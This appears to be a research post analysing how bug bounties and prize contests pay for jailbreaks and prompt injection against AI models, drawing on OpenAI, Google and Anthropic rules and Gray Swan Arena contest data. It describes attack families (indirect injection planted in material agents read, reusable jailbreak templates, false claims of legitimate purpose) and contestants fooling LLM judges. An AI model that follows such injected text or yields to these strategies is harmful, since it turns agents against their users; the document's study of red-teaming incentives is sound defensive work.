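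The biology prize looks less generous next to OpenAI's rewards for ordinary security flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes base rewards of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones. A five-tier loyalty scheme also gives larger bonuses to people who keep finding flaws. Biological jailbreaks need different skills, but some experienced hackers could do either kind of work, and since November 2026 they have had more reason to look for software flaws.

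### Partial successes without a price

Under the GPT-5.5 rules, someone whose prompt worked on four of the five questions might get a smaller award, but OpenAI had not said how much it would pay or what would qualify. Suppose writing a report takes ten hours, which the finder values at $500 in total, and a typical partial award is $2,000. Reporting is then worth the effort only if the chance of an award is above 25%. Finders who don't know the amount or the chance may reasonably not bother, especially if they have never dealt with OpenAI.

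A finder also has a reason to delay reporting a partial attack, because OpenAI could block it before the finder has extended it to all the questions. If the finder sees a 10% chance of turning it into a full success and being first, keeping it quiet has an expected value of $2,500 at the old prize and $5,000 at the new one. An uncertain $2,000 for reporting early is unlikely to outweigh that. Doubling the main prize could therefore delay reports of partial attacks, or prevent them if the finder never completes the attack.

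The 2025 rules were better for one kind of partial success, because OpenAI promised $10,000 for a set of prompts that together answered every question. OpenAI later dropped that promise and left the payment for such a finding to its own discretion. This flexibility is useful because partial attacks can range from trivial to alarming in ways that are hard to price in advance. It could even favour an unusual technique that works on only two questions. But whoever finds an attack has to trust OpenAI to recognise its value. A fixed minimum payment would reduce that uncertainty and still let OpenAI pay more.

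When a developer raises a reward, people may also learn to hold attacks back. The reward for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 was $25,000 at the start of July and $50,000 after the 9th, so a finder who had waited would have doubled the payment. Pogorelec reports that when OpenAI raised its security rewards in November, it promised to pay the difference on bounties awarded in the previous 30 days. The announcement of the higher biology reward contains no such promise. A finder who waits risks a rival reporting first, but that risk is small if few people are searching and success is rare.

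### Vetting and secrecy

Anyone who succeeds in one of these bounties has a method for getting dangerous biological information out of a product already on the market, so OpenAI has good reason to check participants before offering them money to look for one. For the 2025 bounties, it invited people from a list of trusted biology red-teamers and accepted applications from others with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk.

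Vetting probably raises the average skill of participants, but it also favours people with an affiliation and a documented track record over anonymous hobbyists, whose methods may be closer to those used in real misuse. Applicants in 2025 also had to submit a 150-word plan. Reviewers can judge a plan more easily if it uses a familiar technique, and an applicant with an original idea might not want to reveal it before being accepted. The July 2026 announcement asks only for a name, affiliation and experience. But past applicants to the GPT-5.5 bounty do not have to apply again, so the earlier selection will still have some effect.

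People who haven't been accepted into the program have little reason to look for biology jailbreaks, because they can't win the prize. OpenAI may also suspend or ban the accounts of users who repeatedly seek practical help with biological weapons. The company's public Safety Bug Bounty covers other problems, such as attacks that hijack AI agents. A user who finds a biology jailbreak by accident may not know whether reporting it would get them banned.

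The case for secrecy is similar to the case for vetting, since a report may contain the model's dangerous answers as well as a working attack. OpenAI does not give this reasoning in its bounty announcements, but it applies it to other safety material in the GPT-5.6 system card. It withholds details of some biological threat scenarios from the card because they may be information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm. It shared those details with selected outside experts instead.

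These arguments justify keeping prompts and answers secret, perhaps permanently, since an old method may work again on a later model. They are much weaker reasons to withhold how many people took part, how long they searched, and how many succeeded. An attacker would learn almost nothing about how to repeat the winners' work from knowing how many there were. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra shows that OpenAI's outside testers can describe a weakness and its repair without publishing a usable method.

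The non-disclosure agreement may also deter researchers who need publications or who think public pressure makes companies fix problems faster. Participants who sign may be unable to share what they tried, which could lead them to repeat each other's failures. But they may also try a wider range of ideas because they cannot copy one another. Without data on their attempts, it is impossible to tell which effect is larger.

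### What the lack of published results can reveal

None of the bounty announcements gives the number of participants, attempts or winners in an earlier round. When OpenAI replaced the GPT-5.5 bounty with the standing program, it did not say whether anyone had won the $25,000. Results for GPT-5.5 would have been particularly useful because SecureBio had assessed the model's biological capabilities but had not systematically tested how well its safeguards resisted jailbreaks.

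Outsiders can learn almost nothing from participants' silence, because the agreement binds winners and losers alike. OpenAI's silence is slightly more informative, since the company can publish its own results. It would have some reason to advertise a failed search as evidence of strong safeguards, so its silence could be weak evidence that somebody won. Suppose an outsider starts with a 20% belief that someone won, and thinks OpenAI would announce a win 10% of the time and a failed search 30% of the time. After hearing nothing, the outsider should raise the estimate only to about 24%.

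OpenAI does publish some embarrassing results. The GPT-5.6 system card reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its testing, often within hours. But those results concern a different subject and come from testers with far more access, so they cannot replace the missing biology results.

The July increase is a better clue, because OpenAI doubled the reward for GPT-5.5 as well as GPT-5.6, although only 18 days of GPT-5.5 testing remained. Raising the GPT-5.5 reward would have made no sense if someone had already won and only the first success counted. Most likely, either nobody had won by July 9 or OpenAI had begun to pay for later successes too.

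Even if nobody had won, outsiders couldn't infer much about how well GPT-5.5's safeguards worked. Anthropic published hours and query counts, which allow a rough estimate of how often its participants found universal jailbreaks. Outsiders can't make a similar estimate for OpenAI's biology bounties because they know neither the number of successes nor how much searching participants did.

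## Public programs that do not pay for jailbreaks

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run public bug bounties that exclude jailbreaks. People OpenAI has not accepted into its biology bounties can still report other flaws through its public programs, but those programs normally pay nothing for a working jailbreak. That probably keeps most people from looking for jailbreaks.

### What 264 AI companies accept

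Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the reporting rules of 264 companies whose products depend heavily on AI. They took the companies from nine product lists by Gartner, a market research firm. They searched bounty platforms, company websites and search engines, and found 168 sets of rules. Two of them independently classified 100 sampled passages about AI, with strong agreement, and one of them then classified the rest.

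Ninety-six companies, or 36%, had no public way to report a flaw. About 40% ran a paid bounty program. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their rules, and whether those companies would accept a report depended heavily on the type of flaw. In the table, "model extraction" means copying or stealing a model, and "prompt injection" means giving an AI system instructions that override its intended ones, often by planting them in a web page or email that it reads.

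| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Bypassing authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

Only 11 companies mention jailbreaks, so one company changing its policy would move the acceptance rate by nine percentage points. The categories also overlap. Someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon could report the finding as a jailbreak or as a harmful output, and companies are more willing to accept harmful outputs.

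Companies whose rules don't mention AI may still accept reports about it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has fixed prompt injection flaws although its rules don't mention them. The survey also lacks data from inside private programs, and it ends in August 2025, before OpenAI and Google opened their current AI bounties.

Companies that pay for AI flaws generally pay at least as much as they do for ordinary flaws. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties with public reward information for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same for AI flaws as for ordinary ones, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. The low acceptance rate for jailbreaks therefore doesn't seem to come from a general reluctance to pay for AI flaws.

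To compare the rules with real harm, Piao and colleagues used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI. Of 1,130 incidents up to December 2024, they linked about 320 to 47 of the companies. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26%, and misinformation for 15%. The paper's introduction says most incidents are content safety problems, but these two categories add up to only 41%. Still, only 5% of the companies accept reports of such problems.

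The comparison is less informative about jailbreaks. A chatbot can cause a content safety incident without being jailbroken, for example by inventing a scandal about a politician. Failures and limitations of AI systems made up another 25% of the incidents and privacy problems 11%, which leaves at most 23% for deliberate misuse and everything else. The database also relies on journalists and members of the public noticing a problem. A fraudster who gets useful help from a chatbot has no reason to tell anyone, so the incident counts can't show how common jailbreaks are in real misuse.

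### The rules at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

In April 2023, OpenAI opened the first of its two public bounties, which was for security flaws, and asked people to send model safety problems through a separate form. Its reason, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, was that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed."

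The second, the Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March 2026 for safety and abuse problems that don't count as security flaws. It pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Eligible findings include text that hijacks someone else's AI agent, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, and ways around an account ban.

OpenAI lists jailbreaks as out of scope for this program, but its other rules make it unclear whether that exclusion covers every jailbreak. It separately excludes ways around its content policy "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as getting the model to use rude language or give information that is easy to find with a search engine. That condition would be unnecessary if no jailbreak could qualify. OpenAI may also pay, case by case, for other flaws that create a direct path to user harm and have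 "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Someone who finds a serious jailbreak could try this route, but would have to recommend a specific fix without seeing OpenAI's filters or training data.

In October 2023, Google's criteria for AI reports excluded harmful answers that people could find online anyway (Google, 2023). Two years later, Google launched a dedicated AI program with rewards of up to $20,000. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues are out of scope, although Google still encourages people to report them.

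The exclusion of prompt injection is only partial. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Google pays for attacks, including prompt injections, that make one of its AI systems take a harmful action or leak a user's private data. Payment depends on the effect on the victim. According to the post, Google still refused at that time to reward people for getting a model to produce forbidden content. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) describes a later pause on reports to Google's open-source program, but the pause does not affect the AI program.

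Anthropic's public HackerOne program covers flaws in its infrastructure and code. The May 2026 rules exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. In them, Anthropic asks people to email it jailbreaks with enough detail for staff to replicate them, but mentions no reward for doing so. By contrast, it may pay $100 for a security report that leads only to a change in its documentation.

The legal position of someone who emails a jailbreak is also less clear. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over vulnerabilities disclosed under its policy, but the policy doesn't specify whether an out-of-scope jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. The separate HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 gives some finders a more formal way to report them.

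OpenAI's private bounties cover biology, and Anthropic's cover weapons and cyberattacks. None of the three companies publicly advertises a reward for jailbreaks that help with fraud or harassment.

### Who gets hurt by a jailbreak

Piao and colleagues counted the reasons companies gave for excluding AI flaws of all kinds. Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, five cited poor reproducibility, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the flaw. Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks were that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that a complete fix may be infeasible.

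Google's first reason reflects how security teams judge flaws. If someone edits a web page in their own browser to show a false bank balance, the bank has nothing to repair, because nobody else sees the change. A flaw becomes serious when it lets the attacker change what other customers see or do. By this standard, a user who gets a chatbot to swear has affected only themselves.

But a user who wants help with a phishing campaign or a pathogen is the attacker, and the victims may never have used the chatbot. Keeping the model's answer in the user's own session may even help the attacker, since no victim sees anything suspicious in time to complain. Google's reason is therefore a poor one for ignoring jailbreaks that help with serious crimes, though it is a good one for ignoring those that produce rude jokes.

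The survey's counts suggest that companies care a lot about who the victim is. Of the companies surveyed, 10 of 14 accept prompt injection, but only 3 of 11 accept jailbreaks. Difficulty of repair does not seem to be the main obstacle, because both attacks exploit a model's tendency to follow cleverly written text and neither has a complete fix. One difference is that prompt injection can turn a product against the company's own customers. Model extraction hurts the company itself, and 9 of 10 accept it. These numbers are small, and the companies in each group may differ in other ways, but OpenAI's safety rules also fit the pattern. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, finders must own the test accounts they use as victims, a rule that makes little sense for an attack whose victims are outside the product.

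Many companies in the survey also build on a model that someone else trained. A travel site can't retrain the model behind its chatbot, and it may reasonably regard a general jailbreak as the model developer's problem. Excluding jailbreaks then does little damage, as long as the company tells finders where to send their reports. Piao and colleagues recommend that application companies either forward reports to the model's developer or disclose which model they use. If a company does neither, a finder may not know whom to contact.

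### Paying for flaws that have no complete fix

OpenAI keeps its 2023 objection in the rules of its newer program, as quoted by ITPro: "we cannot reward requests for general product improvements." Retraining a filter can block many versions of an attack, though seldom all of them, and Anthropic's new classifier blocked many versions of the jailbreak that Amazon reported. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay for jailbreaks in their private bounties, so both must see some value in reports that don't lead to a permanent fix.

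Google has also paid for problems that have no complete fix. The phrase in the title of Piao and colleagues' paper comes from Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which describe abuse risks as "often inherent to product features". The paper cites this as a reason companies give for excluding content safety. Google's rules use it for almost the opposite purpose, to explain why abuse, unlike security flaws, needs protections that limit misuse at scale. The same page makes abuse risks in Google's services eligible for the program. Google could apply this reasoning to jailbreaks but has chosen not to.

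A better version of the objection is that a company may have to keep paying for variants of the same jailbreak. A company that repairs a security flaw pays for it once, because the flaw can't be reported again. If rewordings of a jailbreak keep getting past the filter, a public offer of $250 for each could cost $250,000 for 1,000 of them and teach the company little after the first few dozen. A first-report rule would limit the cost only if staff could agree on which rewordings were duplicates. Private bounties avoid most of this problem by admitting fewer people and requiring an attack that works on a whole set of questions. The lack of a complete fix is therefore a reason to limit how many jailbreaks a company buys from the public, but it hardly justifies buying none.

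The demand for demonstrable harm is also sensible in part, because a developer gains little from learning that its model will repeat what is in a library book. Google's 2023 test, whether the answer is already available elsewhere, separates trivial findings from serious ones quite well in principle, but the finder has to know what is available elsewhere and whether the model's answer is correct. Most people can't judge that for a weapons question, and nobody should test the answer by following it. Requiring finders to prove harm will therefore exclude some of the most dangerous findings along with the trivial ones.

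A company can reduce this difficulty by choosing the question itself, as Anthropic did in its 2025 public form for reporting universal jailbreaks. According to the forum post, Anthropic gave finders a specific question about biological weapons that the model had to answer, and promised to contact them within seven days if their submission succeeded. The finder only had to obtain the answer, and Anthropic could judge how dangerous it was. Adding a small reward to a form like this would cost little.

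### The 50% condition

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same attack can fail on one attempt and work on the next. For attacks in which planted text hijacks a victim's agent or extracts the victim's data, OpenAI requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. The forum post describes this as a condition for every submission, but OpenAI states it only for that category and elsewhere requires issues to be "consistently reproducible". According to the post, OpenAI will accept partly reliable attacks if their impact is high and the finder shows that the result was not a fluke.

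The condition exists because staff need to see the attack work and then check that a fix has stopped it, and unreliable attacks make both jobs slower. The last column of this table shows how many failures in a row staff would need to see after a fix for there to be a less than 5% chance of seeing that many if the fix had done nothing.

| Success rate per try | Meets a 50% condition | At least one success in 20 tries | Failures needed to check a fix |
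|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes | Over 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | No | 99% | 14 |
| 8% | No | 81% | 36 |
| 1% | No | 18% | 299 |

An attack that works 8% of the time is far below the threshold, but someone who tries it 20 times has about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once, if the tries are independent. Checking a fix for it takes 36 runs, compared with five for an attack at the threshold. Doing those runs by hand is tedious, but a developer can automate them on its own model.

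Low success rates can matter even for hijacked agents, the category the condition applies to. An attacker who plants text on a web page doesn't need it to work on any particular visitor. If 10,000 agents read the page and the attack works on 8% of them, it hijacks 800.

A would-be jailbreaker can also retry, but retrying carries a risk that the simple calculation leaves out. At an 8% success rate, a user fails 11.5 times on average before the first success, and each failure may alert the developer. If each failure carries a 5% chance of losing the account, the chance of getting an answer before a ban is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.92 × 0.05), or about 63%. Someone who needs ten such answers has only about a 1% chance of getting them all on one account. New accounts would improve those odds, so an unreliable jailbreak is more dangerous when the developer is worse at recognising returning users.

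A minimum success rate is therefore least harmful to the developer when an attacker needs many answers and monitoring is good. It is more harmful when a single answer is enough to do the damage, or when the attacker can spread attempts over many accounts or victims.

A threshold also makes payment a matter of luck for attacks with success rates close to it. If staff tried each attack ten times and required five successes, an attack that really works 60% of the time would fail the check about 17% of the time, and one that works 40% of the time would pass about 37% of the time. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many tries count. A finder whose attack works about half the time has good reason to improve it before reporting it, which delays the report, and a finder whose attack works 8% of the time may abandon it.

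### The June 2026 critique

The forum post argues that the bounties for AI safety problems at all three companies are too narrow. It leaves ordinary security bounties aside, so for Anthropic this criticism applies to the restricted jailbreak bounty and not the public HackerOne program. The post says that a terrorist group would need only one successful attempt, and calls for rewards whenever a model gives substantial help with weapons or cyberattacks, even if the jailbreak rarely works. It also points to how little OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had paid. By June the program had rewarded six findings, and the average payout over the previous three months was $250, its minimum.

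Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reports earlier figures from Bugcrowd, which hosts the program. A few days after the March launch, OpenAI had rewarded two findings at an average of $500. If the next four earned $250 each, the program had paid about $2,000 in total by June. The post dates the program's start to July 2025, but that is when the first biology bounty opened, so the six rewards came in about three months rather than a year.

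OpenAI's security program had rewarded 417 findings by the time of Quinn's article, with a recent average payout of $590.95. That is about 12 findings a month over nearly three years, compared with about two a month for the safety program. The security program also started faster. Fortune (2023) counted 14 vulnerabilities on Bugcrowd a day after the program's announcement, with an average payout of $1,287.50, although most rewards were between $200 and $300.

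The post offers three explanations for the safety program's low figures: OpenAI's systems may already be robust, which the post's author considers most likely; too few people may know about the program; or OpenAI may be interpreting the rules narrowly to save money. Another possible explanation is that some findings submitted as safety reports were counted in the security program's figures, since OpenAI can move submissions between the two programs. The figures don't show which explanation is right. They also aren't evidence of how hard OpenAI's models are to jailbreak, because the safety program doesn't normally pay for jailbreaks.

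Some of the post's proposals would be hard to argue against, such as advertising the programs inside the chatbots and publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, with dangerous details removed. The advertising would reach people who run into a flaw by accident, and the examples would save finders from working on things that will never qualify. Another proposal is for companies to study whether the programs help at all.

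The companies have a stronger argument against rewarding a single success. Suppose an attack works once in 10,000 tries and each try costs a cent. One success would cost about $100 on average, so a $250 reward would let anyone with a script profit by repeating an attack that is nearly useless to a criminal. A lower threshold, such as 5% over a stated number of tries, would still admit the 8% attack while making flukes unprofitable.

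Companies could also object to inviting everyone to look for weapons information. Someone might find it, and a public reward would give malicious users an excuse, because anyone whose account the company flagged could claim to be hunting for a bounty. The separate test environment suggested in the post would partly solve this problem. Bounty hunters who had signed up to use it would have no reason to attack the ordinary product, so the developer could keep treating attacks on that product as suspicious. The test environment would need the same safeguards as the real product, though, or the reports would describe a different system.

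The post also suggests having language models grade public submissions to save staff time. That would make a broader program cheaper, but finders would learn to write answers that satisfy the grader, and staff would still have to check any submission serious enough to earn a large reward.

### Higher pay for security flaws

While OpenAI kept jailbreaks outside its public programs, it raised its rewards for security flaws. The top reward rose from $20,000 in 2023 to $100,000 in March 2025, when the company published *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). In November 2026 OpenAI added bonuses that can bring the total for an exceptional finding to $172,000. Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI also plans extra bonus pools for people who test newly launched features.

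| OpenAI program | Highest advertised reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|
| Security Bug Bounty | $172,000 with bonuses | The public |
| Biology bounty | $50,000 | Approved applicants |
| Safety Bug Bounty | $7,500 | The public |
| Jailbreaks outside biology | None advertised | – |

OpenAI's top security reward is about 23 times its top safety reward. OpenAI has good reasons to pay more for security, because a critical flaw in ChatGPT could expose many users' data at once, and the highest payments will be rare. But if skilled finders choose targets by reward, as they seem to have done at Google, the gap will draw them towards security. The effect should be largest for people who can do both kinds of work, such as specialists in attacking AI agents. Someone who finds that an agent can expose private data will want to present it as a security flaw to avoid the safety program's $7,500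 limit. The gap won't draw away jailbreak specialists who can't find software flaws, but OpenAI advertises no reward outside biology to keep them looking.

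## Prize contests that pay for many successful attacks

People without an invitation to a private bounty can earn money from jailbreaks by entering prize contests. The organisers set fixed start and end dates, choose the models and list the forbidden acts. Software judges most entries within moments, and a leaderboard ranks contestants by how many targets they have broken and how quickly. A contest may pay hundreds of people for the same attack, which a bounty with a novelty rule would pay for only once.

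The main example is the Arena, a website where Gray Swan, which helps run Anthropic's cyber bounty, has held contests since September 2024. In *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024*, Dziemian invited contestants to jailbreak "as many LLMs as possible, as quickly as possible" in the first contest. Gray Swan counted 631 participants, who made 100,000 attempts on 25 models while competing for $40,000 in prizes.

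### The 2025 prize rules

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan ran a much larger contest on AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a payment system. Contestants tried to get 22 anonymised models to commit 44 forbidden acts, such as disclosing another patient's medical records. They could attack some agents by chatting with them, but for others they had to use indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads. The contest therefore collected both jailbreaks and attacks that make an agent act against its own user.

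Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* sets out how the $171,800 in prizes worked. A "break" is a successful attack.

| Prize | Total | What earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards | $86,000 | The most breaks in a weekly wave or overall, with ties decided by speed |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | An equal share for each break, up to a limit |
| First to finish | $25,800 | $300 for being first to break a model on every act in a wave |
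| Over-refusals | $10,000 | Finding the most harmless requests that models refused |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | $100 each for the first 50 new users to succeed |

Each contestant could score once for each combination of model and act. A second method of breaking the same combination earned nothing, but a contestant could reuse one method to score on every combination it broke. Only the over-refusals had to be meaningfully different from one another.

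Excluding the over-refusal prizes, the contest paid an average of about $2.60 for each of its 62,000 breaks. Few people would spend a week on an attack worth $2.60, but one that works on 500 targets would earn about $1,300 at that rate. The rules therefore favoured attacks that were easy to adapt to many targets.

Five contestants tied for the lead by breaking 924 of the 968 combinations of model and act, and speed decided their order (Gray Swan, 2025). Gray Swan added two of the models late, so 924 may have been the highest score available. The fourth-placed contestant won the most money, $9,262 compared with $7,332 for the leader, presumably because of the prizes for being first to finish.

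The two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet received more chats than any other model, even though every break paid the same and other models were easier to break. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest, took about 15 chats per break, while the stronger version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 68. The limit of one break per combination kept contestants working on the most robust models, because those who had broken the easy targets could score again only by attacking the hard ones.

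### One attack on many targets

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 contest participants made 1.8 million attempts and broke every model on every act tested. When the researchers tried successful attacks on other models, attacks that had broken a robust model tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses.

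Most attacks were closely tailored to one model and act, but a significant minority worked on many models and acts with small changes. To find these, Zou and colleagues converted each successful single-message attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then linked very similar attacks on different acts. One template, in which the attacker only had to replace the request, worked for 58% of the acts on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

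Contestants' accounts are consistent with these incentives. Croft, in *Agent Red-Teaming*, interviewed Kameron, one of the five people with 924 breaks, whose general approach to one task worked on every model except the Claude 3.7 Sonnet versions. Kameron spent several hours rewording it before trying a different approach, which worked in ten minutes. The prize rules gave Kameron no reason to try a second approach until the first failed, so the difficulty of the target led to the new one. Another of the five, Wyatt Walls, called the competition "a race" and the winning prompts "not best practice".

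Gray Swan's next large contest on agents, in late 2025, covered only indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and prizes totaled $40,000. The researchers reran 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, on the other models, where they worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the sampled attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, worked on Opus.

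Some of this asymmetry may come from how people compete. Contestants could develop an attack on a weak model and then adapt it to a stronger one, so an attack that broke Opus may already have worked elsewhere. Whatever the cause, attacks on robust models are more informative, and the contest collected few of them. Contestants broke Opus in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 60 times, which is less than 1% of all successful attacks. The developer of a robust model would learn little about that model from most of the other 8,600 successes.

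### Counting attacks and counting people

Contest records include failures and repeats as well as successes, so they can show how often contestants used each family of attack and how well it worked. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label every attempt with strategies from a list of 27. Attempts received about four labels each on average, so the groups in this table overlap.

| Strategy | Attempts | Success rate | Approximate successes |
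|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a legitimate reason for the act | 138,511 | 3.5% | 4,850 |
| Imitating the model's own reasoning | 13,878 | 4.3% | 600 |
| Switching languages | 1,550 | 1.9% | 29 |

Attacks that claimed a legitimate reason produced about 165 times as many successes as attacks that switched languages, mostly because people tried the first method far more often. The two success rates differed by less than a factor of two. A rule that paid only for novel attacks would have hidden the gap in the number of successes.

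These frequencies depend heavily on a few people. The 50 most active contestants made about 88% of both the attempts and the successful attacks, so on average each contributed about 60 times as many as each of the other 414. If a few of these 50 had preferred a different strategy, the table could look very different.

Dziemian and colleagues removed a contest entry only if it exactly matched another one aimed at the same model and scenario, so lightly edited copies remained. They then found five groups of similar successful attacks that each covered at least three scenarios. The largest contained 63 attacks, all from one person, on 21 scenarios and nine models. Another had 19 attacks from nine people. The first group is more than three times as common as the second if we count attacks, but only one-ninth as common if we count the people who used it.

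The number of attacks that use a template shows how far it can spread once somebody has it, while the number of people who use it better indicates how likely a newcomer is to think of it. A developer that wants to know which attacks malicious users will probably discover on their own should therefore count people, which a contest's records make possible.

The five groups contain only 117 attacks, which suggests that near copies made up a small part of the data. But the search excluded templates that contestants reused on several models in only one or two scenarios, so it understates the amount of reuse.

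Repeats also affect how the contest's totals grow. For each model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, whereas discoveries in software bounties usually slow after the first weeks. The models stayed vulnerable under continued attack, but contestants may not have kept finding new methods, because an old template counts again whenever it breaks another target. Dziemian and colleagues link sharp increases for two models to contestants discovering templates that worked widely.

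### What the judge accepts

Contestants earn money when the judge accepts an entry, so they have a reason to look for mistakes in the judging as well as weaknesses in the model. In the 2025 contest, a program checked some acts, such as forbidden tool calls, and three language models judged others by majority vote. Contestants could appeal against a rejection, first to a stronger model and then to experts at the UK AI Security Institute. They had no reason to appeal against a wrong acceptance, so appeals corrected only wrong rejections.

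Zou and colleagues checked some accepted entries by hand and found several that broke the rules. One task was to make an agent write in French, which its instructions forbade. A contestant got it to repeat, 100 times, a French word that looks almost the same in English. Another task required an agent to overcharge for insulin while knowing that this was wrong, but a contestant passed by convincing the agent that the price was fair. Other contestants supplied disguised forbidden text and had the model return it.

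A small error rate in the judge can spoil much of the data on a robust model. Suppose a judge accepts every real success and 1% of failures. If 10% of the submitted attacks work, about 8% of accepted entries are false. If only 1% work, about half are false. Contestants who discover what the judge wrongly accepts will raise these shares, and they have the most reason to exploit its errors on models they can't break honestly. Zou and colleagues used a stricter judge to choose attacks for the benchmark they built from the contest, which should remove some of the false entries.

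A contest's success criteria affect which attacks it records, even when the judge makes no mistakes. In most scenarios of the late 2025 contest, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply. About 24% of the attacks that made Opus take the harmful action also passed the second check, compared with about 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rest of those attacks on Opus counted as failures, although a thief who has already taken the money may not care whether the victim finds out.

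The contest has a looser reliability standard than OpenAI's public bounty, which requires some attacks to work at least half the time. Contestants could retry an attack until it worked and then submit it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. The contest therefore records unreliable attacks that a bounty would reject, but a single success doesn't show whether an attack usually works or worked by chance.

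### Prizes for creativity, brevity and efficiency

Under Gray Swan's 2025 prize rules, contestants could earn most of the money by reusing an attack that already worked, though hard targets and new weekly tasks encouraged some invention. The rules fit poorly with the claim in *Test Safety at Scale*, Gray Swan's page for AI developers, that contestants "are incentivized to find what's new, not re-run what's known."

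At least one small round did pay for originality. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* describes a five-day contest at a 2025 hacking conference, with four $250 prizes. Human judges were to reward the most elegant attack, the best use of persuasion, and the most creative abuse of the model's tools or instructions. The fourth prize was for the shortest successful exchange. Speed mattered only as a possible tie-breaker for that prize, and further successful attacks earned nothing, so contestants had a reason to keep looking for an unusual method after their first success. But the round had only $1,000 in prizes and one model to attack, which was too small to show whether paying for creativity produces different attacks.

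Prizes for brevity are easier to judge because software can count words. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes a contest, on another set of tasks, that paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge. Rivals could take the prize by finding a shorter one. The organisers wanted to encourage innovation, and the rule probably does discourage the very long prompts that some contestants rely on, such as one of more than 4,000 words that Kameron wrote with Claude's help. But it also pays people to trim existing attacks, and a shorter version of a known method may teach a developer little.

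A contest can also penalise failed attempts. In the 2024 SaTML competition, held with an academic conference on machine learning security, teams built defences to protect secrets held by a language model, and other teams tried to extract them. According to *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024), the best attack extracted the most secrets in the fewest attempts. The organisers published all 137,063 chats from the attack phase, in which 35 teams broke at least one defence.

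The SaTML rule makes contestants behave more like a malicious user whose account could be banned after too many failures. The Arena's rules reward persistence, since an attack that works on the fiftieth attempt earns as much as one that works on the first, apart from the time lost. Checking whether a contestant extracted a secret is also a clearer test of success than asking a language model whether an answer is harmful. But the results cover only one kind of goal, and someone good at extracting a password may not be good at getting instructions for a weapon.

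Microsoft's contest from December 2024 to January 2025 used a third kind of scoring, which gave more points for harder levels. Contestants attacked an assistant that read email. The Arena contest banned automated tools, but Help Net Security's *Microsoft* notes that teams in Microsoft's contest could submit attacks by program, which makes many variations easy to produce. The resulting data, which Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) published in *LLMail-Inject*, therefore can't be compared directly with attempts that people wrote by hand.

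### The case for volume

The organisers argue that a large crowd finds weaknesses that a developer's own testers miss. Andy Zou adds in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the Arena, that good results on fixed tests can give a false sense of security. Dziemian and colleagues similarly argue that such tests keep using old attacks while attackers move on to new ones. Gray Swan has repeated its prompt injection contest several times since late 2025, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

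A large number of attacks also makes it easier to compare models. A contest fixes the attackers' goals and the test conditions, which gives its success rates context that Chouldechova and colleagues found missing from much red teaming. In the late 2025 contest, most models faced between 130 and 160 different people, and the number of attackers was not clearly related to the success rate. The differences between models are therefore unlikely to come mainly from some models having more attackers than others.

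The absolute rates are less meaningful because they depend on what is counted and which targets are chosen. For the 2025 agent contest, Gray Swan's figures imply that attacks succeeded in 3.5% of chats, while Zou and colleagues give an overall success rate of 12.7%, counted by session. In the later contest, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that used tools such as shopping or health services, but 2.5% against coding agents. A different mix of scenarios would have changed the overall rate even with the same models and contestants.

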